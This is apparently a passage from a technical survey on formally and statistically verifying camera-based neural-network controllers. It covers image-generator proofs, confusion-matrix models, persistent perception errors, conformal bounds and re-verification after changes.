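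The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. The 10,000 training images came from a flight simulator and showed one 200-metre stretch of one runway. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. They also narrowed the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator often produced flawed images near the ends of the original range. To check how well the generator covered the training images, they computed the distance from each one to the closest image the generator could produce. This check revealed that one generator, which they rejected, left out large parts of the centre-line dashes, but it cannot detect anything missing from the training images themselves.

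Later work has mostly tried to make the bounds tighter. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes a method that joins several steps of the control loop into one large network, so that errors don't build up from step to step. On the taxiing problem, the older method's final set of reachable states was 175% larger than the new method's.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, removed the latent variables, so their generator produces exactly one image per state. They trained it to reproduce mainly the pixels that affect the controller, and to make the controller act as it would on the original image. The table compares it with a generator that has latent variables. The first two columns of numbers give the average width of the proven interval for the safety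 margin, and the last two give the average deviation from runs with the original camera, as a share of the state range:

| System | Width, with latent variables | Width, without | Deviation, with | Deviation, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| balancing a pole | 0.963 | 0.014 | 5.49% | 0.80% |
| car on a hill | 0.322 | 0.173 | 3.52% | 0.07% |
| pendulum | 1.533 | 0.793 | 0.13% | 0.08% |
| braking car | 1.832 | 0.477 | 5.26% | 4.45% |

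The narrower intervals come from a generator that produces one image per state. This assumes that the state determines the image, which is not true of camera images. The assumption does little harm in these four systems, because they are all simulations in which the state largely determines the image. On a real road, it would leave out changes in light and weather. Geng, Li and colleagues say that their certificates hold only for the loop with the generated images, and that large lighting variations may be a problem.

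Even without latent variables, the program left 56% of the starting states undecided after 800 seconds for the braking car with four uncertain quantities. For the pole, this share was 8%.

One can also compute the images from a three-dimensional scene. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) bounds every image a camera could capture as it moves through a continuous range of positions. The scene consists of Gaussian splats, which are soft coloured blobs that a program fits to photographs. This makes the geometry explicit, and the method accepts a set of scenes as well as a single scene. Someone still has to choose that set, and a scene fitted to photographs from a sunny afternoon does not show how the place looks at night.

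### Using measured error rates as probabilities

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, leave the images out of the model. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and counted how often it reported each result for each true state. Such a table of counts is a *confusion matrix*. For the heading, sorted into three classes, dividing each row by its total gives:

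| True heading | Images | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The model uses these percentages as transition probabilities. At each step, it draws a reading from the row for the true heading, the controller steers by that reading, and the aircraft moves. The model's size doesn't depend on the network's size. A model checker took less than 0.1 seconds to compute the probability of leaving the taxiway within 30 steps.

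Such a table fits the theory of neuro-symbolic games, even though the theory's perception functions are deterministic. After each move, the environment draws a label with probabilities that depend on the true cell and stores it as an extra coordinate. The perception function then returns that coordinate. The draw has finitely many outcomes, so the exact method still applies. The opponent sees the whole state, so it knows when the network's label is wrong, which can make the guarantee lower than it would be against a real opponent.

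Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, use the network's measured error rates to design the controller. In their main example, a robot travels between waypoints, and at each one a network predicts whether the robot would collide with another moving agent. Two quick checks run alongside the network. One tests whether its confidence is at least 80%, and the other whether small changes to the input would alter the prediction. The results sort the inputs into four groups, each with its own error rates. The program then searches for rules on when to go and when to wait that give the robot at least a 0.9 probability of completing the journey without a collision, and that trade safety against travel time as well as possible. The network in this example reads five numbers, not an image, but the method only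 needs its error rates.

Error rates estimated from a finite sample are uncertain, and estimates of zero are the most dangerous. TaxiNet did not report "right" for any of the 2,101 images of an aircraft heading left, so the model assigns this error zero probability. With 95% confidence, the data show only that its probability is below about 0.14%. Over 100 steps spent heading left, the chance of at least one such error could therefore be as high as 13%. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for their safety results, but they ignored transitions that never occurred in the data and could not analyze more than four steps within two hours.

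### Errors that persist from frame to frame

This method's models draw a new error at every step, but real errors often have lasting causes, such as low sun or a dirty lens. This is the method's most serious weakness, and a larger sample does not fix it.

Suppose a network misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, and the car hits the pedestrian if the network misses three frames in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability for a given set of three frames is 0.1³ = 0.001. If the same condition causes all of them, the first miss makes the other two certain, and the probability is 0.1. All the situations in this table have the same confusion matrix:

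| How misses arise | Probability of three in a row |
|---|---|
| independently in each frame | 0.001 |
| 42% of frames in the darkest fifth of runs, 2% in the others | 0.015 |
| each miss leads to another with probability 0.8 | 0.064 |
| in every frame of a run or in none | 0.1 |

Persistence can also make a system safer than the independent model predicts. If one miss in three frames were enough to cause a crash, the crash probability would be 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 with independent misses but only 0.1 with fully persistent ones. So always raising the computed risk is not a valid correction for persistence.

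Putting an interval around the miss rate does not solve the problem either. If the miss probability can take any value between 8% and 12% at each step, the probability of three misses in a row is still at most 0.12³, or about 0.002. The interval would have to contain the miss probability given everything that has happened before, which may be close to 1 after a first miss.

TaxiNet's runtime guard shows how much it can matter whether failures are independent from one image to the next. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. About 82% of images pass, and the network's heading accuracy on those is 76%, compared with 70% on all images. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row. With a limit of ten, as in their model, the probability of an abort at each step would be 0.179¹⁰,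 or about 3 in 100 million, if failures were independent. But an image taken a moment later from the same place is nearly identical to the previous one. If one failure meant that all ten images failed, the probability would be 17.9%.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, deal with one lasting cause by splitting TaxiNet's images into bright and dark ones. The network classified the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. They built a separate confusion matrix for each group and combined blocks of 20 steps with constant light. They also built a pooled model, which in effect draws the light afresh at every step. The table gives the highest probability of an error, meaning that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away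 from it, if it starts in the centre and pointing straight ahead with probability at least 0.9:

| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| bright | bright | 0.030 |
| bright | dark | 0.323 |
| dark | bright | 0.368 |
| dark | dark | 0.551 |
| pooled | pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled figure is about ten times the risk on a bright day and not much more than half the risk in the dark. The accuracies imply that about 43% of the images were bright. If 43% of runs were bright throughout and the rest dark throughout, the overall risk would be at most 0.33, which is not far from the pooled figure. The pooled figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for an operator whose flights match the dataset, but it would badly understate the risk for one who taxis mainly at night.

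Watson and colleagues also prove a bound for blocks in any order, which is useful when nobody can predict the light. From suitable starting distributions, the probability of an error within k blocks is at most 1 − 0.694ᵏ. The bound reaches 97% at ten blocks, so it is valid but not very informative for long runs.

Within each block, the model still treats errors as independent from step to step, so it leaves out a shadow that confuses the network for five seconds on a bright day. In a game, the modeller can add such a cause to the state as a condition that tends to persist, with its own row of error rates. If the cause is unknown, the cautious choice is to let player 2 pick the percept wherever an error seems possible. This covers every pattern of errors but often makes the guarantee very low.

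### Bounding the error of whole runs

Conformal prediction offers a middle way between assuming independent errors and allowing any error at all. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, apply it to networks that estimate quantities such as a position. The simplest version for whole runs works as follows:

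1. Record N runs of the system, with the true state and the network's estimate at every step.
2. Give each run a score, which is its largest estimation error.
3. Sort the scores and take number k as the bound, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

A new run then stays within the bound at every step with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, the bound is the 95th smallest score. The new run's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls among the lowest 95 with probability 95%. This requires the runs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability distribution, as with independent runs under the same conditions.

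Each run counts only once, so the errors within it can depend on each other in any way. If the misses in the pedestrian example come in long series, the recorded runs contain those series too. Bounding each step separately is also valid but needs more runs. For 20 steps and an overall failure probability of 5%, each step's bound may fail with probability only 0.25%, so getting any bound requires at least 399 runs, compared with at least 19 when whole runs are scored.

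A single error bound for all situations can still be far too wide, since a camera may work well at low speed and blur at high speed. Geng, Waite and colleagues therefore divide the state space into regions with separate error bounds, choosing the regions to keep the later safety analysis as precise as possible. They tested this on a simulated car that drives on a hill and estimates its state from images, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner. In both cases, the sets of reachable states were significantly smaller than with bounds that vary only over time. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) had introduced the idea earlier, using only the hill example.

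The resulting bound can be used in a game in the same way as an approximate preimage. In the line example, an estimation error of at most 0.1 makes the percept uncertain for x between 0.9 and 1.1. In this case, worked out earlier, the controller that stays on "left" and switches on "right" still secures 1.96 from x = 2.

The bound may fail in 5% of runs. No run can lose more than 2.5, the largest possible total, so the expected loss from these failures is at most 0.05 × 2.5 = 0.125. Subtracting this leaves a guarantee of 1.835. If the bound covers only the first 20 steps, the later steps add less than 0.0001 in total because of discounting.

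This calculation holds only if the opponent behaves as in the recorded runs, which is a severe restriction for a game. Suppose 2% of the recorded runs pass through a tunnel in which the network is badly wrong. A 95% bound need not cover any of those runs. An opponent who forces the agent into the tunnel every time then breaks the bound in every run, even though the statistics were correct. Separate bounds for each region help if there are enough runs through the tunnel, but 2% of 99 runs is about two, and a 95% bound for the tunnel alone needs at least 19. Even with enough runs, the tunnel's bound holds only if the errors there don't depend on how the opponent brought the agent into it.

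### What to check again after a change

Retraining a network can move every border between its labels, even if its overall accuracy stays the same. For a network that reads coordinates, the program has to compute the regions again and solve the game again. For cameras, it depends on the method:

| Change | Image generator | Error rates | Conformal bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| retrained network | repeat the proof | measure the rates again and repeat the analysis | record new runs and repeat the analysis |
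| new control rules, same network | repeat the proof | keep the rates for each state and repeat the analysis | record new runs and repeat the analysis |
| new light, weather, place or camera | collect new images, then check or retrain the generator and repeat the proof | measure the rates on new images and repeat the analysis | record new runs and repeat the analysis |

Katz and colleagues trained their generator without using the controller, so it can still be used when the controller changes. The generator built by Geng, Li and colleagues learns which pixels matter to one controller. A retrained controller may rely on pixels that this generator reproduces badly, so engineers have to measure the generator's accuracy again and may have to retrain it.

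Conformal bounds need new runs after the network is retrained because the network influences where the agent goes. The retrained network makes different mistakes, the controller reacts to them, and the agent reaches states that were rare in the old recordings. Running the new network on the old images would not show this change in which states are common. The change affects error rates less because they are estimated separately for each state, provided there are enough images of the states that have become more common.

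A change of setting can change the probability of error even if the network and the camera stay the same. In Watson and colleagues' simulated racing car, the highest probability of an error over four track segments was 6.9% if all were right turns and 33.8% if all were left turns. Tests on a clockwise circuit would have greatly underestimated the car's probability of error on an anticlockwise one.

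*Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends Calinescu and colleagues' method to changing environments. After an update to the network, the program measures the network's uncertainty again and computes a new controller from the results, all while the system is running. The new guarantee depends on how well the latest data represent the new setting.

Collecting such data takes longer than recording the required number of frames, because the images must be independent. To show with 95% confidence that a network misses at most 1% of pedestrians, engineers need 299 independent images with no misses. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second contains 300 frames, but they show the same pedestrian in the same light and may provide little more evidence than one independent image.
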